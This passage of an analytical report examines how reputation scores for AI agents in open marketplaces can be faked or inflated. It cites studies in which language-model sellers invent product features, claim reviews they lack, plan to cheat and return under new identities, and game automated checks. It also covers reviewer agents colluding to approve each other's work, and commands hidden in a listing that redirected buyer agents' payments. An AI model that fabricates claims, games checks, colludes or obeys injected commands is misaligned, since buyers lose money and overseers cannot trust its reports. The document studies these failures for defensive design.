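Feedback with evidence was flagged at least as often as feedback without it. On Base, the study flagged the reviewers behind 92.6% of the records with a payment proof, the same share as for records with no evidence. On Ethereum, it flagged all 40 records with a payment proof or a task reference. Xiong and colleagues say this is because nobody checks the evidence field, so a reviewer can enter anything.

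But many of the payments are real. On Base, 669 records give an x402 payment number that matches an actual transfer, and 668 of those transfers went to the shared escrow of the Agent Commerce Protocol, the system through which agents on Virtuals hire one another. Owners may have bought from their own agents through the escrow, much as Revenue Cell's operator did on Agoragentic. Or the study may have flagged genuine customers whose wallets a platform had funded. The payment record does not show which happened, because money for every seller goes to the same escrow address and the deposit does not identify the job.

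### What a false rating costs

The median network fee for one feedback record was $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BNB Smart Chain and $0.0027 on Base. Since the median agent needs only one top rating to reach 90, these are also the median costs of getting an agent there.

On Base, the translator's owner would pay about three cents for the twelve top ratings that raise the translator's average from 92 to 95, compared with $10 in commission for the ten false jobs in the earlier example. At the median fees, writing 155,300 records, as many as the three registries held in May, would cost roughly $620.

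The fee leaves out some of the work, such as creating and funding new wallets, but an attacker does not need a new wallet for every rating. The contract lets one reviewer rate the same agent repeatedly, and Xiong and colleagues found a reviewer on Base who had rated one agent 1,181 times.

To show that manipulation is worth the cost, the researchers compared the fee with the money agents receive. Among agents on Base that they could link to at least one x402 payment, the median had received $0.70. They conclude that manipulating a score, which requires a $0.0027 fee, costs 259 times less than the "value at stake".

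That ratio does not measure an attacker's profit, because posting a false rating does not give anyone the 70 cents that the agent has already earned. The profit would come from additional sales, minus the cost of delivering them, and the study did not measure whether a higher score increases sales. The payments are also an uncertain measure of value. They exclude everything paid through escrow, which makes the figure too low, but they may include money that owners sent to their own agents, since Ling and colleagues found that most x402 payments on Base stayed within a single wallet or cluster.

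Even if we ignore the ratio, a seller would need very little extra business to profit from false ratings, provided that at least some buyers choose by the score. If a service charges one cent per call and costs almost nothing to run, one additional sale pays for three false ratings on Base or two on BNB Smart Chain. On Ethereum, it takes six additional sales to pay for one false rating.

### What remains without the suspected reviewers

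Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers as likely Sybil identities if their wallets received their first funds from a common source. They then recalculated the scores without these reviewers' feedback. The last two rows cover only agents with feedback from both flagged and unflagged reviewers. A positive number means the flagged feedback had raised the score.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
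|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no other feedback | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Agents with both kinds of feedback | 164 | 154 | 2,677 |
| Median effect on their scores, in points | +11.0 | −9.1 | −0.2 |
| Mean effect on their scores, in points | +10.9 | −11.5 | −5.2 |

The flagged feedback typically raised scores only on Ethereum. Of the 164 agents there, 144 had a valid file and a declared service, and their median increase was 15.9 points. In one group, nine wallets with a common funder wrote 90 ratings of three agents, and 89% of those ratings were 100. Xiong and colleagues infer that attackers concentrate on agents that buyers are likely to choose. This fits the figures, but agents with a working service may also attract more feedback of every kind.

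On BNB Smart Chain, the flagged feedback lowered the typical score, but this isn't good evidence of sabotage. The group of 20 wallets that wrote 21,863 records gave a score of exactly 70 in 73% of its ratings. So many 70s lower the average of any agent that other reviewers rated higher, whatever the group's purpose. The wallets wrote 6,295 records in their busiest 24 hours, so a script probably produced the ratings.

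The results for Base are even harder to interpret because the median effect is close to zero and the averages may combine ratings with yes-or-no entries, such as the thousands of zeros labelled "trade". A five-point fall could come from a change in the mix of labels rather than from worse reviews.

These shifts describe only the small minority of agents that had feedback from both flagged and unflagged reviewers: about a tenth of rated agents on Ethereum and Base, and fewer than 4% on BNB Smart Chain. Across the three chains, 28,425 of the 34,461 rated agents (82%) had feedback only from flagged reviewers. The median and mean effects exclude these agents because they have no score from unflagged reviewers to compare against.

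The suspect feedback therefore mainly gave a record to agents that would otherwise have had none. This can help a new seller more than a few extra points would, because a single rating of 100 satisfies any program that checks only for a minimum average. On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets that each gave ten agents a rating of 100. All but one of these wallets then became inactive. At the median fee, the 800 ratings cost about $2.16, not counting the cost of preparing the wallets.

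The flag can mark honest reviewers as fake and miss some fake ones. A company that funds its customers' wallets leaves the same trace as someone running a group of fake reviewers. The basic test also ignores wallets that received their first money from a smart contract, including those 80.

Reviewers who weren't flagged may not be customers either. Liu counted 980 feedback records for the first 10,000 agents on Ethereum. They came from 197 addresses, and one address had written 645 of them. Common labels included "liveness" and "reachability", which suggests that some of the feedback came from programs checking whether agents respond. Such checks can be honest and useful, but they don't show that an agent did any work for anyone. Liu therefore treats the concentration as a reason for closer inspection and doesn't accuse anyone of fabrication.

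### Is filtering the registry's job?

The standard's designers never claimed that the raw average was trustworthy. According to the earlier draft from Ethereum Improvement Proposals, the standard's contribution is to make feedback public in a common format, and its designers expect other developers to build the systems that judge reviewers. The first version, from August 2025, already left most scoring to software outside the blockchain.

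One argument for this division of labour is that a 20-dollar translation and a medical diagnosis need different safeguards, but a rule in the shared contract would apply to both. A contributor to the standard's discussion thread on the Ethereum Magicians forum opposed a built-in deposit for this reason. Without a way to resolve disputes, they argued, a small deposit would not provide enough security for most uses, and a more specific mechanism would exclude many of them.

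The registry's summary function helps somewhat with filtering because it requires callers to name the reviewers. If a buyer names only reviewers it already trusts, neither manipulation formula works, because the average excludes ratings from the attacker's wallets. But a careless developer can use another function to fetch all of an agent's reviewers and pass that list to the summary function, which brings back the unfiltered average. Under SATI's manual, catalogues should let users filter by reviewer, but each user still has to decide whom to trust.

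Xiong and colleagues answer that the outside systems the design relies on have not yet emerged. Nobody has built the general reputation system for reviewers that the specification anticipates. Filtering by label does not make ratings comparable, since people use the same label with different scales. Services that calculate their own scores outside the blockchain start from the same feedback, most of which has no supporting evidence. The researchers want the registry itself to provide a safer default, with standard scales, verified interactions and a limit on the influence of connected wallets.

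Both positions are partly right. The study's attacks exploit the unfiltered mean, which the designers had warned against using, so they don't show that every system built on ERC-8004 must fail. But better filtering can't make up for a lack of real customers. A buyer who used the study's flag as a filter would have no score for 82% of the rated agents and would have to judge them some other way.

An earlier draft of the standard allowed only scores from 0 to 100 and required the agent's signed permission for each reviewer. The version in use dropped both requirements. The wider range of values lets developers record revenues, response times and trading losses, but it also makes the attack with one extreme rating possible. The permission rule would have done little to stop owners from rating their own agents with a second wallet, but it would have let agents block ratings from strangers, including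 rivals who wanted to lower their scores.

According to the vendor RNWY, Davide Crapis, a co-author of the standard, suggested on a February 2026 podcast that independent services could monitor agents, but RNWY's account has no independent confirmation. Xiong and colleagues sent their findings to the Ethereum team and revised their paper after receiving its comments. The version of 20 October 2026 still recommends the changes for a future revision of the standard. *AgentValve* (2026), a paper from the same month on authorising payments in open AI markets, still describes ERC-8004 as a proposed standard and uses the figures from May. In the only later count, the forum analysis of Ethereum to 9 June, 95.2% of registered agents had no reviewer, the same share as four weeks earlier.

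## How can a score rise when the transactions and reviews are real?

Scores can be too high even when every review is real, because customers are often generous. The best evidence comes from markets for human work, which have much longer records than any agent marketplace. Filippas, Horton and Golden (2020), in *Reputation Inflation*, studied a large online labour market where employers hire freelancers for tasks such as programming, design and data entry. Employers gave an average of 3.74 stars out of five at the beginning of 2007 and 4.85 in May 2016. The share of contracts with a perfect rating rose from 33% to 85%.

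The translator from the earlier example has 18 five-star ratings and two one-star ratings, an average of 4.6 stars. In that labour market, the same record would have been far above average in early 2007 and below average in 2016.

Filippas and colleagues found rising ratings in four other marketplaces: a competing labour market, a home-sharing platform, a market for short-term rentals of a durable good, and a market for local services. In the services market, the platform assigns a nearby provider to each customer, so the rise there can't come from customers returning to their favourites.

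### Better service or easier grading?

Ratings should rise if the work gets better, for instance because weak freelancers leave. To separate this from falling standards, the researchers used the written reviews as a second measure of satisfaction that was less prone to inflation. They trained a model on 1,492 reviews from the earliest quarter to predict star ratings from the text, then applied it to all later reviews. If employers had become happier without changing their standards, the predicted ratings would have risen as fast as the actual ones.

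In quarterly averages, the actual ratings rose from 3.96 to 4.86, but the predicted ratings reached only 4.25. The part of the increase that the text doesn't explain is

(4.86 − 4.25) / (4.86 − 3.96) = 0.61 / 0.90, or about 68%.

A model trained on 10,555 reviews from later years predicted a final average of 4.35, which reduces the share of the rise attributed to lower standards to 57%. In a 2017 version of the paper, Filippas and colleagues put that share at no less than 35–45%. The exact share is therefore uncertain, and these estimates could be too low because written praise can also become inflated.

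A simpler comparison supports the same conclusion without a model. Employers who called the work "terrible" gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 stars in 2015. Ratings also rose among both new and experienced employers, and for jobs under $100 and over $1,000, so a change in the mix of jobs or customers is unlikely to explain the increase.

The platform also asked employers for private feedback, which it promised not to show to freelancers or other employers. About 15% of employers said privately that they would probably or definitely not hire the freelancer again, but fewer than 4% publicly gave three stars or fewer. Of those who answered "definitely not", 28.4% publicly gave four or more stars. Over nine months from June 2014, average private scores fell while public ratings of the same contracts rose slightly.

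### Why reluctance to do harm pushes the average up

Filippas and colleagues explain the rise with a model of what a bad rating costs. It reduces what the freelancer can earn on the next job by an amount Δw. The employer bears a share c of that loss, as guilt or as fear of an angry response, and telling the truth is worth b to the employer. After a bad job, an employer therefore gives a good rating anyway if

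b ≤ c × Δw.

In the paper's example, half the freelancers are strong and succeed at 80% of jobs, and half are weak and succeed at 20%. Suppose a successful job is worth $20 and a failed one is worth nothing. If all employers are honest, a freelancer with a good rating has an 80% chance of being strong, and one with a bad rating has a 20% chance. Their next jobs are then worth $13.60 and $6.40 on average, so a bad rating costs $7.20. An employer who feels a third of that loss will hide a failure unless they value honesty at more than $2.40.

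False good ratings make all good ratings less informative, which narrows the gap between $13.60 and $6.40. Suppose honesty is worth $1.80 to every employer, and c, the share of the loss an employer feels, is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The market then settles where a bad rating costs $4.50. Employers report a failure honestly only if they feel less than 1.80/4.50, or 40%, of that loss, so 40% of them do. Half of all jobs fail in this market, but 80% of the ratings are good.

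In this version of the model, a bad rating does less harm as more employers lie, which slows the inflation. Filippas and colleagues also argue that a given low score becomes more harmful as ratings rise. This can happen if employers excuse mediocre work but still report disasters. Suppose 100 jobs include 20 mediocre ones and 10 disasters. If every employer is honest, a third of the bad ratings are for disasters (10 of 30). If employers excuse 15 of the mediocre jobs, the share rises to two thirds (10 of 15). A bad rating now suggests a much worse freelancer, so the next employer is even more reluctant to give one.

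In March 2015 the platform announced that private scores would count towards a new public average on each freelancer's profile. It updated the average only after every five new scores, so freelancers usually couldn't tell who had given which score. Private scores began to rise immediately, although the tone of the written reviews barely changed. The gap between the actual scores and those predicted from the review text grew by about 0.13 points on a ten-point scale.

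The effect is small, but fear of retaliation from an individual freelancer doesn't easily explain it. The researchers conclude that many employers don't want to damage someone's prospects. They acknowledge that freelancers may instead have begun asking for high private scores once those scores had consequences.

It is unclear how strongly the same reluctance affects agent marketplaces. Under the model, inflation is greatest where a seller has few transactions and buyers have little to go on besides the score, as is true of most agents in the open registries. But a buyer may feel less guilty about giving a bad rating to a program than to a person, and guilt matters even less if a language model writes the review.

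Inflated ratings can still be useful. On the freelance platform Upwork, where almost everyone has a high reputation, *Trustworthiness in Enterprise Crowdsourcing* (2018) found a correlation of only 0.25 between workers' reputations and their task scores, but workers with high reputations still did better on average than workers chosen at random. *Learning from Online Ratings* (Hui, Klein and Stahl, 2023) reports a more optimistic result from a model calibrated to eBay data, in which 25 transactions are enough to identify a seller's type correctly more than 95% of the time. Few agents in the open registries have that many ratings.

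### Ratings given in exchange for ratings

If buyers and sellers rate each other, each has another reason to rate generously. A seller can retaliate against a bad rating, or give praise in the hope of getting some back. Two agents that regularly hire each other could exchange high ratings in this way without either owner running a fake account.

One remedy is to hide both ratings until both sides have submitted them or the deadline has passed. The labour market in *Reputation Inflation* did this with a 14-day limit. A marketplace on a public ledger could hide ratings with the commit-reveal procedure that OKX's evaluators use for their votes. Another remedy is to prevent sellers from giving buyers negative ratings, so that they can't retaliate. After eBay did this, its ratings became more informative and buyers more satisfied, according to research that Filippas and colleagues cite.

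Safeguards against retaliation don't address reviewers' reluctance to harm a seller. On Airbnb, revealing the guest's and host's reviews at the same time reduced the percentage of five-star ratings by only 1.2%. All five marketplaces in *Reputation Inflation* had such safeguards, and ratings still rose in every one.

Making reviewers answer for their own ratings may work better. *Crowd Guilds* (2016) tested this in a two-week experiment with 300 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a market for small online tasks. Workers assessed one another's work, and in one group the assessments determined each worker's level and were tied to the assessor's own reputation. That group's assessments were more accurate and less inflated than the control group's. They also predicted accuracy on tasks with known answers better than the workers' Mechanical Turk acceptance rates did. In an open registry, though,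 a reviewer's reputation only matters if the reviewer can't easily escape it by opening a new wallet.

A marketplace could also limit the number of top ratings. The US Army allows its senior raters to give the top rating, "most qualified", to no more than half of the officers they assess. But a quota is hard to apply to customers who buy one translation and never return.

### The case of Kai Gritun

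An agent can also build a reputation through sheer volume. On 1 February 2026 an account named Kai Gritun appeared on GitHub, where open-source projects keep their code in repositories. Gooding reported in *AI Agent Lands PRs in Major OSS Projects*, written for the security company Socket, that within two weeks the account had opened 103 pull requests (proposed changes that a project's maintainers can merge or reject) in 95 repositories.

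The agent then wrote to Nolan Lawson, a Socket developer who maintains the database PouchDB. It introduced itself as an autonomous AI agent, said it had more than six merged pull requests on the agent platform OpenClaw, and offered to work on his project. On its GitHub profile, the agent advertised paid help with setting up OpenClaw but didn't disclose that it was an AI agent. Socket inferred from this that the agent was "reputation farming", or generating activity to look trustworthy.

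CSO Online's *Open source maintainers being targeted by AI agent* (2026) reports that the pull requests resulted in 23 commits, or recorded code changes, across 22 projects. So at most 23 of the 103 pull requests (22%) had been merged by then, and maintainers were still considering some of the others. Gooding names the development tool Nx and a plugin for the code checker ESLint among the projects that merged the agent's work.

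*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) reports that maintainers of well-known repositories had merged 6,774 of 11,048 closed pull requests from coding agents, or 61%. Kai Gritun's success rate is lower, but it also counts pull requests still awaiting a decision, which the 61% excludes.

The accepted changes were useful. Socket said they had improved open source, and it reported no malicious code. Under the definition used here, they count as contribution because independent projects received changes they would not otherwise have had at that time. To that extent, Kai Gritun earned its reputation. A human freelancer might also fix bugs for free to attract paying customers.

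The case is borderline because of what the agent left out and what others might conclude from its record. Its email mentioned merged pull requests but not those that had failed or were still pending. If all 23 commits came from separate proposals and none of the other 80 succeeded, the beta formula would give (23 + 1) / (103 + 2), or 0.23. A rule that counted only the successes would give 24/25, or 0.96. The agent's record also omits the time maintainers spent on rejected proposals. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) reported that volunteer maintainers complained in March 2026 that autonomous AI agents were flooding them with security reports that lacked specific details.

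Socket is more concerned that maintainers might give such an account access it hasn't earned. In 2024 a contributor known as Jia Tan hid a back door in XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool, after spending years gaining its maintainers' trust. A maintainer who merges a small fix has checked the code but not the contributor's intentions, and if an agent can collect respectable credentials in two weeks, a long list of accepted changes is no longer much evidence of patience or commitment either. Socket sells protection against attacks like the one on XZ Utils, and nothing in the case shows that Kai Gritun planned one.

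A merged change may not be entirely the agent's work. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) examined 475 merged pull requests written with an agent and found that 214 of them, or 45%, were revised between submission and merging. Nearly half of those revisions included bug fixes. If an agent is scored by its number of merged pull requests, it gets full credit for each one, even if a maintainer found the bug or rewrote the code.

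### Choosing only easy jobs

An agent can raise its success rate without improving if it accepts only work that usually succeeds. For instance, the translator's owner could accept standard letters and turn down difficult contracts.

*Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) shows how much this can matter. Maintainers accepted 84.0% of agents' pull requests for routine chores but only 55.4% of those meant to make a program faster. Suppose two equally capable agents each submit 100 pull requests and succeed at exactly these average rates:

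| Type of task | Acceptance rate | Agent A's jobs | Agent B's jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chores | 84.0% | 50 | 5 |
| Documentation | 82.1% | 40 | 5 |
| New features | 66.1% | 5 | 50 |
| Performance | 55.4% | 5 | 40 |
| Expected acceptances | | about 81 | about 64 |

Agent A appears to be 17 points better only because it chose different jobs. If a marketplace subtracted the number of acceptances expected for each agent's mix of jobs, both would score zero. This correction works only if the categories are narrow enough, because an agent could still choose the easiest jobs within each category. The size of a change also matters. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites evidence that maintainers merge larger changes less often. An agent paid for one large change could submit it as ten small ones and collect ten successes.

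The acceptance rates don't measure difficulty alone, because maintainers may review documentation less strictly. They also don't show that agents choose easy jobs deliberately, but reputation gives sellers a reason to do so. *Atelier* (2016), a paper on careers in online work, notes that concern about ratings can discourage people from trying unfamiliar tasks. An agent programmed to protect its score would have the same incentive, and it would refuse the jobs that buyers most need help with.

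### Using a score from another kind of task

An agent's accurate record in one kind of work can mislead a customer who needs another kind. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) gives an invented example. One agent has completed 500 debugging tasks with a 92% success rate, measured by automated tests. A newer agent has completed 50 debugging tasks with 88% success and 30 security audits, checked by human experts, with 85% success. A customer needs an audit of a smart contract that handles $10 million.

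With all tasks combined, the beta formula gives the first agent 0.92 and the second 0.86, so a program that picks the highest score hires the first agent, the debugger. Every entry is correct, but the ranking reverses if only security audits count, because the first agent has no audit record and gets 0.5, while the second gets about 0.83.

People seem to notice this problem when they can see where ratings come from. In an experiment on online work, Corten, Kas and colleagues found that ratings from another platform may increase trust only if they concern the same type of job and the worker has no ratings on the current platform (*The role of contextual and contentual signals for online trust*, 2023). A buying agent that receives a single number can't tell where the ratings came from. Separate records for each kind of task would help, but a seller entering a new field would then have no reputation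 there.

An owner could also use cheap jobs to build a reputation for an expensive one in the same field. The translator could earn a hundred good ratings for menus and then offer to translate a patent application. The menu ratings are honest, but buyers can learn little from them about whether the agent can handle technical or legal terms.

### Satisfying the check instead of the customer

Many marketplaces check work automatically because jobs are priced too low to pay for a human reviewer. An agent can then learn what the check measures. Suppose a translation marketplace tests whether every clause number and amount from the original contract appears in the translation. An agent can copy these correctly and still turn "may terminate" into "must terminate". The translation passes the test, even though the error could harm the customer.

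If an agent does a share q of its jobs properly, and the check passes all of those and a share m of the faulty ones, its recorded success rate is

q + (1 − q)m.

If an agent does 70% of its jobs properly and the check misses half of its faults, its measured success rate is 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.50, or 85%. If the agent learns to avoid only the faults that the check can detect, the share of faults missed (m) might rise to 0.9. Its measured success rate would then be 97%, even though it still does only 70% of its jobs properly. The formula also describes generous reviewers. In the labour-market example, half of the jobs were done properly (q = 0.5) and employers gave good ratings to 60% of failed jobs, so 80% of ratings were good.

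Chishti and colleagues warn that agents can adapt to known tests in this way. They suggest generating new test tasks and giving expert review more weight than automated checks. They didn't test their proposed design on working agents, and although they rank the types of checks, they don't specify how much more an expert review should count than an automated test.

A search for wallets with a common funder, or for money that never leaves a cluster, would miss all of these cases. A generous employer has no hidden connection to the freelancer, and the 22 projects that accepted Kai Gritun's changes did not belong to the agent's owner. The customer did give five stars, the maintainer did merge the change and the test did pass, but these facts don't prove that the work was good or hard, or that the agent can do something else equally well. To judge that, a marketplace needs information that a search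 for fake accounts doesn't provide, such as how strictly each reviewer usually rates, how difficult the job was and what the check could have missed.

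## How do language-model agents behave as sellers, reviewers and buyers?

Guilt or fear of an angry reply could explain why the human employers gave generous ratings. In an agent marketplace, a language model may write the seller's listing, choose among sellers and rate the work. Researchers have tested models in these roles mostly in simulations, where the researchers know the truth about every product and can see when an agent misstates it.

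### Sellers that invent features

In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built simulated markets from real catalogues with 3,350 brands and 793,678 products. A language model acted as each brand's merchant. It saw rivals' listings and some of a product's true features, then wrote its own listing and could add any features. The researchers counted an added feature as fabricated if the product's full catalogue record did not support it.

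They tested two open models, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B, and two closed ones, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash, with 150 listings for each combination of model and instructions. They instructed the models to list only features the product had, but under competitive pressure, 63% to 80% of the features the models added were still fabricated.

The competitive pressure also came from instructions, though. One version told the model that its only objective was to beat competitors on attractiveness. Another told it to include every feature that top rivals advertised, and ended with "Ignore generic disclaimers." A model could easily mistake the honesty instruction for one of those disclaimers. The rates therefore measure how models behave when an owner gives them conflicting instructions, and they may be much lower when the only instruction is to be honest.

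Rewording the honesty instruction did little to reduce fabrication, which ranged across six wordings from 43% to 93% under the first kind of pressure and from 52% to 83% under the second. The only wording that made a large difference warned that false claims lead to complaints and a penalty. Under the first kind of pressure, it reduced fabrication to 48% for GPT-4.1-mini and 43% for Gemini, but the rate stayed at 81% for Gemma and 72% for Llama. Merchants fabricated very little when their products differed from their rivals'.

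### A penalty that uses only complaints

A real platform doesn't have a complete record of what is true about each product. Yang and colleagues therefore designed a penalty called CARP (Complaint-driven Adaptive Reputation Penalty), which uses only the share of buyers who complain. After each round, it lowers the seller's reputation by

c(1 + λr) · max(0, D − τ).

The seller's current reputation, r, ranges from 0 to 1, which the merchant sees as zero to five stars. D is the complaint rate, and τ is the rate the platform allows without penalty because honest sellers also receive some mistaken complaints. The constant c sets the overall severity of the penalty, and λ makes it harsher for sellers with a high reputation. Reputation also recovers each round by ρ(1 − r), a fixed fraction of the gap between r and 1.

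In the simulation, 5% of satisfied buyers complain by mistake, τ is about 0.075 and λ is about 3.6. Suppose that two sellers each start with a reputation of 0.8, or four stars, and that c and ρ have the invented values 0.5 and 0.1.

- **The honest seller** gets complaints from 5% of buyers. This is below 7.5%, so the penalty is zero. Its reputation recovers by 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 and reaches 0.82, or 4.1 stars.
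- **The dishonest seller** gets complaints from 20% of buyers, which is 0.125 above the forgiven rate. The penalty is 0.5 × (1 + 3.6 × 0.8) × 0.125 = 0.2425. After the same recovery of 0.02, its reputation is 0.5775, or 2.9 stars.

Without the forgiven rate, honest sellers would be penalized indefinitely for other people's mistakes. If the penalty were c × D, an honest seller's reputation would settle where the penalty equals the recovery, at 1 − (0.5 × 0.05) / 0.1 = 0.75, or 3.75 stars.

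Yang and colleagues include the factor 1 + λr because they assume that buyers scrutinise a trusted seller less. To set λ, they divide the probability that a misled buyer complains about a seller with zero reputation by the probability for a seller with full reputation, then subtract one. For example, if 92% of misled buyers complain about a seller with zero reputation but only 20% complain about one with full reputation, λ is 0.92 / 0.20 − 1 = 3.6.

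This doesn't entirely remove the trusted seller's advantage, because the forgiven 7.5% is a larger share of a low complaint rate. Suppose both sellers mislead half of their buyers. The seller with no reputation has a complaint rate of 48.5% and a penalty of 0.41c. The top-rated seller has a complaint rate of 12.5% and a penalty of 4.6 × 0.05c = 0.23c, a little over half the other seller's penalty for the same harm.

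### Did the penalty make the models honest?

The penalty alone barely changed what the models wrote. Yang and colleagues ran 30 merchants for six rounds, repeated this in 30 randomly drawn markets, and compared four conditions:

| Condition | Does lying lower reputation? | Extra note to the merchant |
|---|---|---|
| A | no | none |
| B | no | general advice on reviewing its listing |
| C | yes | general advice on reviewing its listing |
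| D | yes | SPARC, which blames the merchant's last change |

SPARC (Self-Penalty-Aware Reflective Correction) is a short note that software adds to the merchant's instructions after its reputation falls. Merchants in conditions B and C received the general advice at the same moments, so that being asked to reflect would not alone explain any difference.

The general advice changed fabrication by no more than four percentage points, and adding the penalty to it made almost no difference. Combining the penalty with SPARC reduced fabrication, compared with condition B, where lying carried no penalty, by 57 ± 3 and 62 ± 4 points for the two open models and by 17 ± 4 and 34 ± 4 points for the two closed ones (95% confidence intervals). For these results, SPARC stayed in the instructions after the first fall in reputation. When it appeared only in the round after a fall, merchants went back to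 fabricating once their reputation recovered.

Yang and colleagues conclude that the models became honest out of self-interest, because lying now lost them sales. But the basic SPARC note includes the instruction "Reverse that specific change this round." If the last change was an invented feature, a model that simply follows this instruction will remove it. A fifth condition, with the SPARC note but no penalty, would have helped separate obedience from self-interest.

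Under the penalty, 62% to 80% of the models' explanations blamed a loss of reputation or sales on the merchant's own added claim, but the models wrote them after a note had suggested that cause, so the explanations don't settle the matter either. When the researchers instead stated in the prompt that unsupported claims lower reputation, fabrication stayed near 50%, compared with 6% to 31% with SPARC. Telling a model to undo the last change seems to work much better than explaining the incentive. A marketplace could send sellers such notes, but an agent's owner who profits from false claims could filter them out.

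The penalty also protects buyers from models that keep lying, because sellers with a low reputation sell less. CARP had the lowest combined harm to buyers and honest sellers of all the rules tested. Honest sellers kept all their sales under CARP, compared with 96% under the beta formula and 91% under a strong flat penalty. All the rules in this comparison were tested with SPARC notes.

### What the penalty takes for granted

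CARP assumes that complaints come from real buyers. If 20 of a dishonest seller's 100 customers complain, the seller's owner can make 167 purchases from other accounts without complaining, which lowers the complaint rate to 20/267, just under 7.5%. If these were one-cent calls on Agoragentic, the commission would total about eight cents. A rival can also attack an honest seller that has five complaints from 100 customers. By making three purchases and filing a false complaint about each, the rival raises the seller's rate to 8/103, or 7.8%, and triggers the penalty. Yang and colleagues leave collusion between merchants to future work.

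The rule also needs enough buyers for the complaint rate to be reliable. An honest seller with 20 buyers has a 26% chance of receiving at least two mistaken complaints in a round, which is a complaint rate of 10% or more. The rule would therefore often penalise small sellers unless the platform combined several rounds or raised τ.

The platform can set τ without knowing who is honest by looking at the sellers with the fewest complaints and assuming that their complaints are mistakes. This works if near-honest sellers are the largest group. But if most sellers used models that fabricate as often as those in the experiment, even the sellers with the lowest complaint rates might include liars, and τ would be too high. Yang and colleagues suggest looking further down the distribution in such a market, but the platform would first have to know that most of its sellers fabricate this often.

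The value of λ is an assumption too, since nobody measured how much less often buyers complain about trusted sellers. A platform could estimate this by auditing a sample of sales at each reputation level.

The models struggled to exploit the forgiven rate. When the researchers told them to stay just below it, they fabricated 47% to 77% of added features and lost their reputation. A seller that calculated perfectly could mislead about 2% of buyers without penalty, or 12.5% if mistaken complaints were four times as common.

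### Newer models under simpler instructions

Sellers made far fewer false claims about quality in *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a simulated second-hand market. The researchers let 100 agents trade for 30 simulated days, then copied the market and ran the copies for another week with different models controlling 20 of the agents. The ordinary instructions asked agents to describe items truthfully and list only what they owned. Across five models and three markets, the tested agents tried to overstate an item's condition only nine times.

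A more common failure was promising one item to several buyers. The tested agents attempted this 71 times under ordinary instructions and 107 times when they also had sales targets and deadlines. A seller that does this may be careless rather than dishonest, but the buyer still doesn't get the item.

Wang and colleagues also told the agents, in addition to their ordinary instructions, to exploit other traders, for instance by listing items they didn't own. The table gives the share of sellers' agreed deals that the platform recorded as completed even though the item was unavailable or worse than described.

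| Model | Ordinary instructions | Also told to exploit others |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.1% | 16.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.9% | 55.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.2% | 16.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 17.5% | 31.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19.7% | 41.4% |

GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 behaved almost the same way until their owner asked them to cheat, and then their behavior differed. A seller agent's honesty therefore depends on both its model and its instructions, and a buyer usually can't see either.

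Some agents also lied about their reputation without being told to. In the original 30-day markets, agents made 297 claims that the platform's records did not support, such as a claim to hundreds of five-star reviews on a profile that had none. Agents running DeepSeek-V4-Pro made 274 of them.

Agents may also plan around the weaknesses of a reputation system. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o sellers about their intentions in a market where ratings were the only safeguard. All said they planned to cheat just before leaving the market, and 63% said they intended to return under a new identity to escape a bad record. Each question had two possible answers, a format that can suggest a strategy the agent would not have thought of. Actual cheating was much less common. In about 46 of 357 sales per run (13%), the goods were of lower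 quality than advertised. Cheating was rarer still when sellers could back their claims with a deposit.

### Do AI reviewers favour models like themselves?

Most evidence on AI reviewers comes from research in which language models grade model-written answers. A model shows self-preference if it gives its own answers higher grades than they deserve. This is hard to measure because a strong model may prefer its own answers simply because they are better, as *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out.

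*Play Favorites* (2025) controls for answer quality and still finds self-preference in GPT judges and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Two weaker Claude models showed almost none, and Llama 3 8B graded its own answers too harshly. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own family, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. The bias was small, about the size of a 0.02 score difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, but enough to reorder two close competitors.

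Other studies found similar favouritism in different kinds of grading. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found that Qwen-based judges of image descriptions favoured another model in their family in nine of 12 pairings, while GPT-4o showed relatively little self-preference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that judges given detailed grading criteria still favoured their own answers, especially when they recognised those answers.

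If agents rated sellers with the same bias, a seller could gain reputation by using a popular model. Suppose reviewers add two points out of 100 when a seller uses their own model family. If 60% of a seller's customers use its model family, its average rating rises by 1.2 points, while a competitor with only 10% of customers in its family gains 0.2 points.

None of these grading studies took place in a marketplace, and comparing two answers is different from rating one you have paid for. The studies don't show whether AI customers are as reluctant as human employers to give a bad rating, or whether agents that trade regularly exchange good ratings. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) found that, in a code-checking experiment, pairs of agents learned to approve each other's unverified work when approval was rewarded, while pairs that never received a reward did not. AI reviewers may also be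 unfairly harsh. *When Reviews Gate Access* (2026) found that language-model agents in simulated peer review committed sabotage that a model of their payoffs had not predicted.

### Buyers doubt boasts but trust the platform's numbers

A seller can fake a reputation by making false claims in its own description or by manipulating the figures that the platform displays. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) tested such claims in a simulation where agents bought meals and hired contractors. One business advertised invented awards, such as a Michelin listing, or claimed to have more than 50,000 satisfied customers. The researchers counted how many of three possible payments it received.

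GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of the manipulation tactics, and the manipulative business usually received less than one payment on average. Sonnet 4.5 barely responded to any of them. Two smaller open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, paid the business more when it advertised fake awards or popularity. Commands hidden in its description were more dangerous, and often directed all payments from the vulnerable models, including GPT-4o, to the business.

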